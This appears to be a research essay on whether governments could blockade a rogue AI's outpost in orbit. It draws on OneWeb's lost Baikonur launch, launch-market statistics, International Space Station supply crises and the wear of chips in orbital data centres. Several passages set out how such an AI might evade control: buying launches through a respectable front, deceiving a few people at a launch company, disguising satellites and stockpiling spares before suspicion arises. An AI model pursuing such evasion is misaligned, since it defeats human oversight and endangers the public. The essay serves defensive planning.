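To keep batteries or other cargo from an outpost, people have to stop the rockets that would carry it. Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, tried something similar on a commercial customer in March 2022, when it set political conditions for launching 36 satellites already at its spaceport. The customer was OneWeb, a British company building an internet network in low orbit. OneWeb rejected the conditions and lost the satellites, but it resumed launches on other rockets less than eight months after the cancelled flight.

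### Thirty-six satellites at Baikonur

OneWeb had launched 428 satellites, about two-thirds of its planned fleet, all on Russian Soyuz rockets, according to Fortune (2022). It bought the flights through the French company Arianespace, which had contracts with a Roscosmos subsidiary. The last flight took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 10 February 2022 with 34 satellites, as Converge Digest reported. Four days later a cargo plane brought the next 36 to Baikonur, the spaceport that Russia runs in Kazakhstan (Glavkosmos, *A new batch of 36 OneWeb satellites arrives at Baikonur*, 2022).

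On 2 March, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine and two days before the planned launch, the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Rogozin, demanded a guarantee that nobody would use the satellites for military purposes. He also wanted the British government to give up its stake in OneWeb. Roscosmos announced that the satellites would stay at Baikonur until the matter was resolved, according to Interfax's *Roscosmos not to return OneWeb satellites until situation with possible launch cancellation is resolved* (2022). Britain refused to negotiate. OneWeb's board voted the next day to suspend all launches from Baikonur, and a day later Arianespace suspended its Soyuz flights because of Western sanctions, Via Satellite (2022) reported. Russia's customers thus gave up five other launches in addition to the one it had threatened to withhold.

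OneWeb had paid in full for the cancelled flight, and Rogozin said that Russia would keep the money. Roscosmos found other uses for the rockets, according to Capacity's *OneWeb's Soyuz-2 launch vehicles repurposed by Roscosmos*. OneWeb took a charge of $229.2 million. SpaceNews broke this down into a $272.3 million cut in the value of property such as satellites and $1 million in lost prepayments, minus $44.1 million in costs that OneWeb no longer expected to pay. OneWeb's chief executive, Neil Masterson, said the 36 satellites were worth only $50 million, so most of the loss probably came from launch costs already recorded in the company's accounts.

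In January 2023 Arianespace was exploring a swap of the satellites for Soyuz parts stranded in French Guiana, an industry source told RussianSpaceWeb. Two months later Masterson said he did not expect the satellites back soon (Roulette, 2023, *OneWeb 'moves on' from Soyuz-stranded satellites as its network nears completion*).

### How OneWeb found other rockets

OneWeb's alternatives looked poor at first. The analyst Claude Rousseau told Via Satellite that Europe's Ariane 5 was about to retire and its successor was not ready, while two smaller rockets did not suit OneWeb's payloads. An Indian launch might be politically awkward, and OneWeb might not want to fly with SpaceX, a direct competitor. Rousseau expected a delay of several months and thought the company could go bankrupt a second time.

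OneWeb chose both options that Rousseau had considered awkward. It announced an agreement with SpaceX on 21 March, 18 days after the board's vote. An Indian rocket launched 36 satellites on 23 October, according to India's space agency (ISRO, 2022), eight and a half months after the last Soyuz flight. SpaceX launched another 40 on 8 December (OneWeb, 2022). Most of the delay therefore came after OneWeb had found a willing supplier, while it waited for the first flight. The last batch needed for global coverage was due to launch from India in March 2023.

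OneWeb's factory made at least two satellites a day, so replacing the 36 lost ones took at most 18 days. Masterson told Roulette that the bigger problem was "securing the launches". Seizing one shipment would likewise do little to an AI that still had working factories on Earth and could reach another rocket.

One supplier's refusal delays a customer's launches but doesn't stop them unless every other supplier also refuses, which never happened to OneWeb. It was a lawful, government-backed company, and nobody was pressing India or SpaceX to turn it away. India also gained by accepting, since the October flight was the first dedicated commercial launch of its LVM3 rocket for the state company that sells launches.

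Suppliers would be much less willing to serve a customer publicly identified as a rogue AI than they were to serve OneWeb. The OneWeb case is a better guide to what would happen if the AI bought launches through a respectable company and only one country became suspicious. The AI could prepare for a refusal by designing its cargo to fit several rockets and booking flights on more than one of them, and might then lose weeks instead of months.

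### Close and distant blockade

John Klein, a former naval officer, has done much to apply the idea of blockade to space. His book *Space Warfare: Strategy, Principles and Policy*, first published in 2006, draws on the naval strategist Julian Corbett, who was concerned with control of sea routes. Klein calls the equivalent routes in space, which include the paths of both spacecraft and signals, celestial lines of communication. According to Whitman Cobb's review, the second edition distinguishes close from distant blocking, and blocking physical movement from blocking radio and network traffic.

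At sea, a close blockade keeps watch just outside the enemy's harbours. A distant blockade controls passages farther away that the enemy's ships have to use. For an AI's outpost, the four combinations would look roughly like this:

| | Close to Earth's surface | Farther out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traffic | Keep rockets on the ground | Intercept cargo in space or where it arrives |
| Radio and network traffic | Switch off or jam ground antennas | Shut the AI out of relay satellites |

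Governments can already do most of this, but they are poorly equipped to intercept cargo in space. Klein proposes spacecraft, which he calls Celestial Demons, to inspect and interdict hostile satellites. According to Pennington and Kanarowski's review, *Space Warfare* (2025), he also foresees a space force modelled on the US Coast Guard but concedes that the political will for it is probably decades away. The closest existing machines are civilian. Milbank (2026) reported that in July 2026 SpaceX launched a Northrop Grumman servicing robot and three pods meant to extend the lives of ageing satellites. A robot like this might be able to grab a passive cargo craft, but one that dodged would be much harder to catch.

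Klein suggests withholding commercial satellite communications from an enemy. The US government has some legal control over its own satellite companies, but Whitman Cobb notes that Klein does not examine whether other countries have similar powers or whether the companies would cooperate. SpaceX disconnected Russian troops in February 2026, which shows that a company sometimes will, at least when its own government does not object.

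She also points out that a blockade of trade in space could harm countries other than its target. Russia wanted to put pressure on Britain, but OneWeb's largest shareholder was Indian, and its other investors included France's Eutelsat and Japan's SoftBank. A blockade of computing satellites could hurt foreign investors in the same way.

### Why launch sites are the narrow point

A distant blockade at sea works best where geography forces ships through a strait. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which its author labels a rough research note, finds no such "Gibraltar-style" chokepoint on the way up from Earth. Rockets can leave in many directions, and spacecraft bound for deep space can take several routes. Forethought also doubts that debris could block the way out, because that would take thousands of tonnes of deliberately scattered fragments.

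A blockading force would need a very large fleet in orbit to have a patrol craft within reach at every possible launch time. Forethought assumes that a rocket takes about eight minutes to climb through the most crowded part of low orbit, so each craft would have only minutes to act. A craft at that height circles Earth in roughly an hour and a half and passes near any given launch site only a few times a day.

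On the ground, however, all the traffic has to pass through a few launch sites. An orbital rocket needs a pad, large propellant tanks and a clear path through the airspace. Forethought considers launch sites very hard to conceal and easy to sabotage. Even the public can follow launches from them. RussianSpaceWeb's *Space exploration in 2026* (2026) lists launches with the site, often the pad, and the time to the second. Roscosmos could stop OneWeb's flight without patrol craft because it controlled the pad and the rocket.

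Supply routes also converge at the outpost if it stays in one place. Cargo for a lunar factory has to travel for several days and land near the factory, so people would probably see the cargo coming. But they could do little about it unless they already had a suitable craft near the Moon.

### Who can launch

One company carries most of the mass that goes into orbit. Fortune reported that SpaceX claims more than 80 per cent of the world total in every year since 2023. Independent estimates for 2025 agree, although the share fell in the second quarter of 2026. The table draws on BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* for 2025 and on its editions for the first and second quarters of 2026:

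| Period | Launches | Total mass (tonnes) | SpaceX's share | Mass on other rockets (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 325 | 2,712 | 82% | 487 |
| January–March 2026 | 72 | 647 | 86% | 91 |
| April–June 2026 | 81 | 733 | 67% | 241 |

SpaceX's share for the first half of 2026 was 76 per cent. Quarterly figures fluctuate, so it is too early to conclude that its lead is shrinking.

The number of organisations that can launch matters as much for a blockade, and it is larger. BryceTech lists 25 launch providers for 2025. One is Europe's Arianespace, and the others come from ten countries: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, Iran, Israel, Germany and Australia. American providers made 193 of the year's launches, Chinese ones 93 and Russian ones 17. Some of the newcomers' attempts failed. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who counts slightly differently, recorded 329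 attempts in 2025 and 226 in 2026 by late September (Jonathan's Space Pages, *Satellite statistics*). SpaceX made 170 of the 2025 attempts, according to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*.

A refusal by SpaceX alone would therefore hurt a large outpost much more than a small one. A fleet of thousands of computing satellites could hardly grow without the company. But the other providers launched 487 tonnes in 2025, more than the mass of the International Space Station, and a small outpost that needed only a few tonnes of chips and spare parts could get them from almost anyone with a working rocket. Supplying a base on the Moon is harder, because only five countries, counting the Soviet Union, had landed a spacecraft there intact by the end of 2025.

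New launch suppliers keep appearing. Seven private Chinese companies flew eight types of rocket in 2025, according to Aviation Week, and Milbank reported India's first private orbital launch in July 2026. But Starship could increase SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit. It might then become easier to blockade a big, fast-growing outpost, though completely cutting off a small one would get harder.

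For a complete cutoff, every government with a launch industry would have to hold firm. If N governments each do so with probability q, and they decide independently, the chance that none breaks ranks is

    q^N

With 11 launch powers, counting Europe's joint programme as one, the chance that all of them refuse is only 57 per cent if q is 95 per cent, and 90 per cent if q is 99 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence one another. A state might also gain from breaking ranks, since the last willing supplier can charge a very high price.

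### Ways to stop a launch without force

Withdrawing launch licences is the most direct way for a government to stop launches by its own companies. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) lists difficulty in obtaining or renewing launch licences from the US Federal Aviation Administration among the company's main risks. The agency could ground most of the world's launch capacity by withdrawing permission. It has no such power over Chinese or Russian launches, and losing a licence stops only an operator that obeys the law.

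Grounding SpaceX would also hurt the government that ordered it. The company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main US national security launch programme in 2025, and all five American crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). Officials would be reluctant to give up those launches because of a suspicion. They might try to block only the AI's payloads, but they would have to know which ones those were.

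A captured launch operator is the most serious weakness, because it would hold the rockets, the paperwork and often the launch site. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Elon Musk holds more than 80 per cent of the votes even after the public offering. A single decision could therefore stop the company's launches quickly, but an AI that wanted them to continue would have to deceive or win over only a few people.

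A launch site's operators can deny a rocket use of the pad or the surrounding airspace. This works well at a government site, as it did when Russia refused to launch OneWeb's satellites, but less well where the launch company owns the pad. A government could still close the airspace, but if the company ignored the order, only force would stop the launch.

Inspecting payloads could catch problems that licensing misses. Forethought notes that satellite makers and launch companies already check nearly everything that flies, mainly to prevent accidents. It suggests that states could agree on compulsory inspections, enforced much as the International Atomic Energy Agency enforces nuclear agreements. There was less than one launch a day worldwide in 2025, which is a manageable number, but those rockets carried 4,544 spacecraft, or about 12 a day. If inspectors opened one in ten at random, a single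 doctored satellite would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that 20 of them all got through would be 12 per cent, so inspection is much better at stopping a fleet than a single satellite.

Forethought thinks that only a state or a large launch company, or someone working with one, could launch thousands of tonnes of debris in secret. Hiding an AI's cargo would be easier. A computing satellite meant for a rogue AI could look exactly like one meant for a bank, and even a full physical inspection might not reveal whose commands it would obey. Inspectors would also have to compare its software with an approved copy and check its processors for tampering. On the same visit, they could check for an emergency reset circuit or a hardware timer that switches off the payload.

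Restricting propellant is a weak way to control launches because most rockets burn ordinary industrial products such as kerosene, methane and liquid oxygen. Specialised parts and the people who know how to use them are harder to replace. When Roscosmos withdrew its technicians from French Guiana shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, Arianespace was preparing a Soyuz there to launch European navigation satellites. That launch did not go ahead, and two Soyuz rockets remained at the site for the rest of the year. SpaceX would be less vulnerable to such a withdrawal because it makes much of its own equipment and reuses its boosters.

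Insurers could refuse to cover suspicious cargo. This would discourage ordinary investors, who want protection if a launch fails, and it could hold up a licence where the law requires insurance against damage to others. However, a wealthy operator could launch its cargo uninsured, and a government that wanted the launch to happen could promise to pay for any damage.

None of these measures affects cargo already in space. Russia's refusal didn't affect the 428 satellites OneWeb had in orbit, which could keep operating without further launches. An AI that expected a blockade could send up spare satellites, chips and propellant while its customers and suppliers still thought they were dealing with a normal business.

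## Interrupted supply of the International Space Station

Accidents have interrupted deliveries to the International Space Station several times, though nobody has ever blockaded an outpost in space. The station orbits about 400 kilometres up, weighs about 420 tonnes and has had people aboard since 2000. Cargo ships bring its food, propellant and spare parts, and some of its water and oxygen. In 2003 NASA grounded the space shuttle, which carried most of the supplies. Three cargo ships failed within eight months in 2014 and 2015, and in November 2025 a launch damaged the only pad from which Russia could reach the station. NASA has often published estimates of when each item would run out, which give some evidence of what would happen if no ship came.

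### Endurance

For anything an outpost uses at a steady rate, its endurance without new supplies is

    E = S / r

where S is the stock and r is the amount used per day. NASA OIG's *NASA's Response to SpaceX's June 2015 Launch Failure* (2016), a report by the agency's inspector general, gives the required food reserve as 216 rations. Six astronauts who each eat 0.8 rations a day use 4.8 between them, so the reserve lasts 45 days. Three astronauts could live on it for 90.

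Boeing engineers used a figure of about 2 kilograms of water per person per day, according to SpaceNews. A Russian cargo ship that failed in April 2015 was carrying 420 kilograms of water, by NASA's figures, which would supply three people for 70 days or two for 105. Recycling makes a stock last longer by lowering r, the net rate of use. *Status of Research On the ISS* (2015), a set of NASA slides, puts the station's water recovery at 75 per cent, which would make the same stock last four times as long. If the recycling equipment broke, water use would immediately return to the full rate.

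The station also burns propellant to regain the altitude it loses to drag from the thin air around it. In 2011 NASA expected that raising the orbit from about 350 to 400 kilometres would cut this use from about 8.6 tonnes a year to 3.6. The ship that failed in 2015 carried 880 kilograms of propellant, enough for 37 days at the higher rate or 88 at the lower one.

Rationing that cuts use by a fraction c multiplies endurance by 1/(1 − c), so a cut of a tenth makes a stock last 11 per cent longer and a cut of half doubles its life. But the outpost lasts only until the first essential item runs out. In November 2016, eating less would not have helped the station's crew stay longer, because the food would last until April, or until June with rationing, but the water would last only until March at normal use, according to NASASpaceflight's *Space Station in good health, prepares for busy Expedition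 50 period* (2016).

### The shuttle grounding of 2003 to 2005

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The three people then on the station had enough supplies to last until June (Los Angeles Times' *Russian, Two Americans on Space Station Grieving*). Water was the most urgent concern because visiting shuttles normally refilled the tanks.

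Russia filled the gap, carrying crews in its Soyuz capsules and cargo in its Progress ships. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Announces Downsizing of Space Station Crew* (2003) lists four planned Progress flights for 2003 and five for 2004, one more each year than before. Boeing's engineers found that these flights could deliver enough propellant, but everyone involved soon concluded that the station could not support three people without the shuttle. From late April 2003 it had a crew of two, which cut food and water use by a third.

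Controllers also saved propellant by moving the station to a higher orbit. The shuttle had needed the station to stay below 370 kilometres. With no shuttle coming, NASA waived the limit, and Russian controllers planned to raise the orbit "as soon as possible and as high as possible", according to SpaceRef's *ISS On-Orbit Status 5 Feb 2003* (2003).

Food still nearly ran out in late 2004. The previous crew had left less food than expected, and a Progress cargo ship due in November was delayed until late December. The American Leroy Chiao and the Russian Salizhan Sharipov, who had arrived in October, were told to eat less from mid-November. *ISS Crew Counts Calories as Food Supply Runs Low* describes a plan to cut each man's intake from about 3,000 calories a day to 2,700 at most, which over five weeks saves only three and a half days' worth of normal meals.

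The two men halved their meat, potatoes and vegetables and filled up on sweets, according to the Associated Press (2004). Chiao told JAXA, the Japanese space agency, that they had each lost about ten pounds (4.5 kilograms). Managers expected 7 to 14 days of food to be left when the Progress arrived. It docked on Christmas Day with 200 kilograms of food, about 107 days' supply. If the delivery had failed, the crew would have gone home and left the station empty.

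The shuttle did not fly again until July 2005. For two and a half years, a supplier with much smaller ships kept the station running but could not support its expansion. In September 2003, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the station as being in "survival mode", with assembly at a standstill. A blockade that let a little cargo through might have a similar effect on an AI's outpost, which would survive but could be kept from expanding for as long as the outpost depended on heavy imports.

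### Three lost cargo ships in 2014 and 2015

An Antares rocket carrying a cargo ship for the American company Orbital exploded seconds after launch on 28 October 2014. On 28 April 2015 a Russian Progress cargo ship reached orbit but spun out of control, and on 28 June a SpaceX rocket carrying another cargo ship broke up 139 seconds after launch. Together the three ships were carrying about seven tonnes, according to the House Science Committee's *The International Space Station* (2015). Only four types of cargo ship served the station, and after the June failure three were grounded or just returning to service (Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX failure adds another kink in station supply chain*).

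NASA aimed to keep six months of supplies on board and would start arranging to bring the crew home if they fell to 45 days' worth. In April it had projected that food would fall to that level in July and run out on 5 September. The day after the SpaceX failure, a spokeswoman called those projections "very conservative" and said that supplies would last well through October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX rocket failure raises questions about space station's vital supplies* (2015). The projected run-out date was now about seven weeks later, even though a ship had just been lost. If NASA's estimates for its own station could be that inaccurate, outsiders' estimates for an AI's outpost would probably be much worse, because they could not count its stocks.

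Russia and Japan filled this gap. Russia moved a Progress launch forward from August to 3 July, and the ship docked two days later with 2.8 tonnes of cargo. A Japanese ship followed in August. By September, NASA's slides showed food lasting until 17 January 2016. Orbital resumed deliveries in December, using another company's rocket, and SpaceX resumed its own in April 2016.

NASA mainly rationed cargo space. It rearranged later loads to rebuild the reserves and packed the remaining ships more tightly. This cut the year's shortfall in cargo for the station's interior from 3.48 tonnes to 2.63, according to NASA OIG. The crew was not in danger, but Martin (2015), in *The International Space Station*, warned that NASA might have to reduce the crew if both American suppliers stayed grounded into 2016.

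Spare parts were much harder to replace than food. The filters in the water recycler were nearly full, and NASA had lost new sets on both the Orbital and SpaceX ships. Mike Suffredini, who managed the station for NASA, doubted that a third set would be ready for the Japanese flight. In April, NASA had projected that water would run out on 17 September without the recycler. The SpaceX ship had also carried an adapter that would let new crew capsules dock. NASA had to assemble a replacement from spare parts, and a year later it expected to launch it in February 2018, 32 months after losing the first.

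### The first item to run out

NASA kept publishing such projections after the crisis. The table shows the dates for early 2016, assuming no more deliveries, from Scimemi (2016), in *International Space Station Status*:

| Item | Down to reserve | Runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 24 June | 10 August |
| Solid-waste containers | 5 August | 27 September |
| Water, normal use | 5 September | 28 December |
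| Water, if the American recycler fails | 25 June | 29 August |
| Oxygen, if both generators fail | 9 February | 15 April |
| Carbon dioxide absorbers, if the main equipment is off | Already there | After about 14 days |

With everything working, food would have run out first, after about six months. But if the machines that clean the air had all failed, the crew would have had about two weeks. The next cargo ship due would have added 65 days of food, eight days of oxygen if both generators failed, and no extra days of water if the recycler failed.

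The supply that runs out first can also be cheap and easy to overlook. In August 2006 the station was due to run out of solid-waste containers eight weeks before it ran out of food, according to SpaceRef's *ISS Consumables Status* (2006). After another Progress failed in 2011, Suffredini said the limit was "potty parts", The Space Review reported.

An AI's outpost could have a similar weak point, such as a seal, a lubricant or a type of connector. People who identified it could concentrate their inspections on that item. But a careful AI would look for the same weak points, and small, cheap parts are the easiest to stockpile before anyone becomes suspicious.

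### The damaged pad at Baikonur

On 27 November 2025 a Soyuz lifted off safely from Site 31 at Baikonur with three people on board. About ten seconds later the platform that technicians use to reach the rocket fell into the exhaust trench, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Russia's only pad for crew launches suffers major damage in 2025*. Russia had no other pad ready for flights to the station. Plesetsk is at an unsuitable latitude, Vostochny was not certified for crews, and the older pad at Baikonur was becoming a museum (NASASpaceflight (2025)). Roscosmos cancelled a Progress due to launch on 21 December.

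The station was well stocked by then. Two American ships, a Dragon and a Cygnus, and a Progress with about 2.6 tonnes of cargo had all launched within three weeks in August and September, and Japan was preparing a new cargo ship, according to NASASpaceflight's *Japan prepares new ISS cargo vehicle as trio of cargo spacecraft deliver* (2025). The American and Japanese ships did not need Baikonur. Propellant was harder to replace than other supplies, because only Progress could refill the Russian segment's tanks. The September Progress had brought some, and the Dragon carried its own engines and propellant for raising the station's orbit.

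The space writer Anatoly Zak passed on early estimates that repairs to the Baikonur launch pad could take up to two years (SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia's Launch Pad Damaged After Soyuz MS-28 Launch* (2025)). Roscosmos announced in March 2026 that it had finished the repairs and scheduled the delayed Progress for 22 March, three months late (NASASpaceflight's *Baikonur Launch Pad restored, clearing path for Progress MS-33 ISS Mission* (2026)). Planners should therefore expect a damaged launch pad to keep cargo from an outpost for months rather than years.

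Russian ships had covered for American ones in 2003 and 2015, and this time American ships covered for Russian ones. The partners kept helping each other even after the invasion of Ukraine, which had ended Russia's launches for OneWeb. An outpost under a complete blockade would have no second supplier, so NASA's projections of when supplies would run out are a better guide to how long it would last than what actually happened to the station.

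### The station without its crew

Every item in the table of run-out dates is there to keep people alive. Without a crew, the station would not need food, drinking water, oxygen, carbon dioxide absorbers or toilets. Most of its cargo would be unnecessary too. The SpaceX ship lost in 2015 was carrying 2,454 kilograms:

| Cargo | Mass (kg) |
|---|---|
| Food and other crew supplies | 690 |
| Experiments and their equipment | 573 |
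| Docking adapter for crew capsules | 526 |
| Station hardware | 462 |
| Spacewalk equipment | 167 |
| Computer equipment | 36 |

Only the station hardware and computer equipment, about a fifth of the load, could have been much use to a robotic station. The useful share was smaller than that, because much of the hardware was for life support, including the water filters and toilet parts.

The station would still need propellant to stay in orbit, and its machinery would still wear out. Pumps circulate ammonia to carry heat to the radiators. When one failed in July 2010, the station lost half its cooling until astronauts installed a spare, which took three spacewalks. They had the spare because earlier shuttle crews had stored several large parts on the outside of the station.

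Four heavy spinning wheels, called control moment gyroscopes, hold the station's orientation without using propellant. One failed in June 2002, and the shuttle didn't bring a replacement until 2005. In April 2004 a small electronic circuit breaker failed and cut the power to a second gyroscope, leaving only two, the minimum needed. Until the crew replaced the breaker on a spacewalk that summer, one more gyroscope failure would have forced the station to hold its orientation with thrusters, which would have used up propellant much faster.

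Solar arrays and batteries also lose capacity with age. An uncrewed station would need its robotic arm for repairs, but the arm itself needs maintenance. NASA's 2015 slides list lubricating the arm's grippers so that they could still latch, which astronauts did on a spacewalk.

NASA can run the station from the ground without a crew, but this makes a catastrophic loss ten times as likely, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Rocket crash may force crew from space station* (2011). Removing the crew ends most of the demand for supplies but leaves no one aboard to make repairs. The estimate is for a station designed for people to maintain. An outpost designed for robots should do better, and an AI on board could respond to a fault even if people had cut its link to Earth. The AI would still need robots able to make the repairs, and spare parts for those robots.

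### Counting spares

For parts that fail now and then, endurance depends on how many failures an outpost can absorb. If f is the number of failures per year among a group of identical parts, k is the number the outpost can lose and still work, and s is the number of spares, then roughly

    E = (k + s + 1) / f

The station's gyroscopes started work in early 2001. One failed in 2002, and controllers shut down another in 2006 because of vibration, so f was about one every three years. The station can lose two of its four gyroscopes and still hold its orientation without thrusters. At that rate, a station with no spares would have too few gyroscopes after the third failure, at about nine years. Two spares would delay that until the fifth failure, at about 15 years. Two failures are too few for a reliable rate, and parts tend to fail more often as they age, but spares clearly extend the time.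 In 2015, NASA planned to run the station until 2024, 26 years after the first launch, although it was originally designed and tested for 15 (NASA OIG). Replacement parts helped make the longer life possible.

An uncrewed outpost with working robots and a good store of parts could therefore last for years after a crewed one had run out of food. But an outpost with no spare for its only cooling pump might fail within weeks, and the AI could reduce the load on the pump only by running its chips more slowly to produce less heat. It could make some other parts last longer by working less, or by shutting down part of the outpost and reusing the components.

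To judge how long a blockade would have to last, governments would need to know how many spares had gone up and how often the parts failed. Cargo lists from past launches would give them a rough count of the spares, provided the AI's suppliers had described the cargo honestly. Failure rates would be easier to estimate for satellites that people had built and tested than for machines the AI had designed itself.

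## How long orbital data centres last without Earth

Computing satellites, the kind of outpost closest to existing plans, need none of the supplies that kept the space station's crew alive. But their chips fail, and under most current plans nobody could replace them. How long a launch blockade would have to last depends on how quickly the satellites wear out.

### Plans and hardware in late 2026

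SpaceX's Starmind is by far the largest plan. It would have up to a million satellites, each 70 to 75 metres in size, at heights between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX had asked for heights up to 2,000 kilometres, according to the summary of its application that the FCC (2026) published for public comment. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, gives the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would have to launch half a million satellites in two years to meet the last one, about 55 times as many a year as were launched worldwide in 2025. The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres. Five are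 American, and of those only SpaceX has FCC approval.

The data-centre hardware in orbit so far is tiny. Starcloud-1, launched in November 2025, is the size of a small fridge and carries an Nvidia AI chip (O'Callaghan, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*). By May 2026 China had launched 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation and run the Qwen3 language model in orbit, according to Forethought. On 1 October 2026 Google announced that a test satellite it had built with the satellite company Planet had launched on a shared SpaceX flight (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four of Google's AI chips. They can run a version of the company's Gemma model for only 15 minutes at a time because the satellite has trouble shedding heat (NPR, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers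 in space*).

Opinions differ on how soon anything larger will follow. Forethought expects orbital computing to remain a negligible share of the world's total until 2030, but thinks it could compete with data centres on Earth within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule. Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory argues that the companies are relying on rough calculations and that physical limits will hold them back for much longer (Tomaswick, 2026, *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*). Tokos also questions whether large orbital data centres can stay cool, and notes that SpaceX relied on the idea when it sold shares to the public (2026, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*). For now, a rogue AI could probably run only a fairly small model in orbit.

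### Half the chips in about seven years

If a fraction f of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

    C(t) = (1 − f)^t

Forethought uses 9 per cent for f, the share of working chips that fail each year. At that rate, 38 per cent of the computing power is gone after five years and half after about 7.3. There is no definite date when the chips run out, because fewer fail each year as fewer remain. The space station's food would have run out on a fairly definite date because the crew ate at a steady rate.

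The 9 per cent comes from a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips that Meta ran on Earth, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, the number of failures in a year would equal about 17 per cent of the number of chips, so Forethought's figure must include only about half of the failures, probably those in the chips and their memory. The other failures matter too, because a broken cable or switch would be just as hard to replace in orbit as a broken chip.

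| Chips lost per year | Lost after five years | Half lost after | Nine-tenths lost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 13.5 years | 45 years |
| 9% | 38% | 7.3 years | 24 years |
| 17% | 61% | 3.7 years | 12 years |
| 30% | 83% | 1.9 years | 6.5 years |

Nobody has yet run enough chips in orbit to know which row is right. Space has no dust or humidity, and a satellite in constant sunlight avoids large swings in temperature. But a charged particle can cause a short circuit that destroys a chip, and vibration during launch can damage joints that fail only later. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, expects many early failures, then a stable period, then more failures as parts wear out. A constant 9 per cent may therefore be too low for the later years.

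A large AI model also needs several chips at once. Suppose each satellite has eight chips and the model needs all of them. If 9 per cent of chips fail each year, only 47 per cent of the satellites could still run it after one year. If each satellite had ten chips and the model still needed eight, 95 per cent could. An AI that expected a blockade would want those spares on board from the start.

A blockaded fleet would fall behind data centres on Earth much faster than it wore out. Forethought estimates that the computing power of new chips per watt rises five- to tenfold every few years. If it rose fivefold in five years, the old fleet would then have about an eighth of the computing power of a new data centre with the same electricity supply. Cutting off new chips could therefore make the AI much weaker relative to Earth within a few years, although it would still be running.

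### Propellant, radiation and design life

Starlink's thrusters are rated for five years, and Forethought expects computing satellites to use similar ones. It also assumes cheap silicon solar cells that lose about 8 per cent of their output a year. To allow for this, its model starts with arrays about 1.5 times the size needed. After ten years they would still deliver 66 per cent of the planned power, but only 39 per cent of the chips would be working, so chip failures would limit computing before the loss of power did.

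A satellite can keep working past its design life. Forethought chose a five-year lifetime partly because newer chips make old ones uneconomic by then, which would not matter to an AI that couldn't get newer chips. Turyshev's design gives the structure and supporting systems 10 to 15 years, and manufacturers rate reaction wheels for 15 years or more.

Propellant also sets a limit, because a satellite in low orbit needs it to make up for drag. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) says that each satellite will carry enough propellant to climb to its working height, hold its orbit, avoid collisions and finally move out of the way for disposal. An AI would not want to dispose of its satellites, so it could use the propellant reserved for disposal to stay in orbit. Satellites that follow the line between day and night would also experience fairly little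 drag, because their solar panels travel edge-on when facing the Sun.

How long a dead satellite stays in orbit depends mostly on its height. As a rough rule, it takes several years to fall from 500 kilometres, a century or more from 800 and many centuries from 1,000. In the sample layout that SpaceX gave the regulator in March, all the satellites were above 685 kilometres and about half were above 945. At those heights, drag would hardly matter during the life of the satellites' chips.

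Radiation, however, is worse higher up. Forethought estimates that chips behind a centimetre of aluminium would receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year at 550 kilometres and 1,000 to 2,000 at 800 kilometres. When Google exposed one of its AI chips to a proton beam, the memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, and nothing had failed permanently by 15,000. A satellite would take about 13 years to reach 2,000 rad at 550 kilometres but only one or two at 800. Thicker shielding would help, and it is cheap compared with the chips. A low fleet would therefore be more likely to fail because its thrusters wear out or its propellant runs out, and a high fleet because radiation damages its chips.

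On these figures, an isolated fleet might keep useful computing power for 5 to 15 years. A blockade of launches alone would therefore take years to have much effect. It would eventually succeed if people kept it up, because computing satellites cannot make chips or thrusters. But the AI would have those years to find another source of supplies, and governments would have to keep cooperating throughout.

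### Robots and a store of spares

Repair robots could extend an outpost's life. Turyshev calculates the upkeep of a one-megawatt orbital data centre in which robots replace worn or broken parts. The data centre weighs about 50 to 75 tonnes and has ten working units, one in reserve, and 200 replaceable cartridges of chips. Each year it needs 5.3 to 9 tonnes of cargo, and its robots do 393 to 419 standard jobs.

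Most of those jobs are planned replacements, largely upgrades to newer equipment. Only about 70 a year deal with random failures or parts at the end of their life, and a blockaded outpost could postpone many of the others. The design keeps 2 to 2.5 tonnes of spares in orbit and assumes that a delivery takes six months. Turyshev cautions that this does not guarantee the whole system would last six months, and one missing type of part could stop it sooner. But stockpiling would be easy. If a Starship can carry 150 tonnes, as Forethought assumes, a single flight before the blockade could double the spares of an outpost of 60 to 75 megawatts.

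Nobody has robots that can do this work yet. A robot controlled from the ground has replaced batteries and cameras on the space station, and commercial spacecraft have docked with ageing satellites to keep them going. Turyshev points out that no mission has demonstrated frequent, automatic exchange of cartridges, or the repair of a broken repair robot. If the robots completed 99 per cent of their jobs, a one-megawatt outpost would still have about four jobs a year that needed outside help. Under a blockade, these unfinished jobs would accumulate.

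### What still comes from the ground

An AI on board would miss some of its ties to Earth much more than others:

| Tie to Earth | Would an AI on board miss it? |
|---|---|
| Control centres | Hardly, if it could run the satellites itself |
| Customers | Only if it could still buy launches or other help |
| Collision warnings | Yes, especially with a large fleet |
| Software | Not for most repairs, but probably for new AI models |
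| Replacement launches | Yes, more than anything else after a few years |

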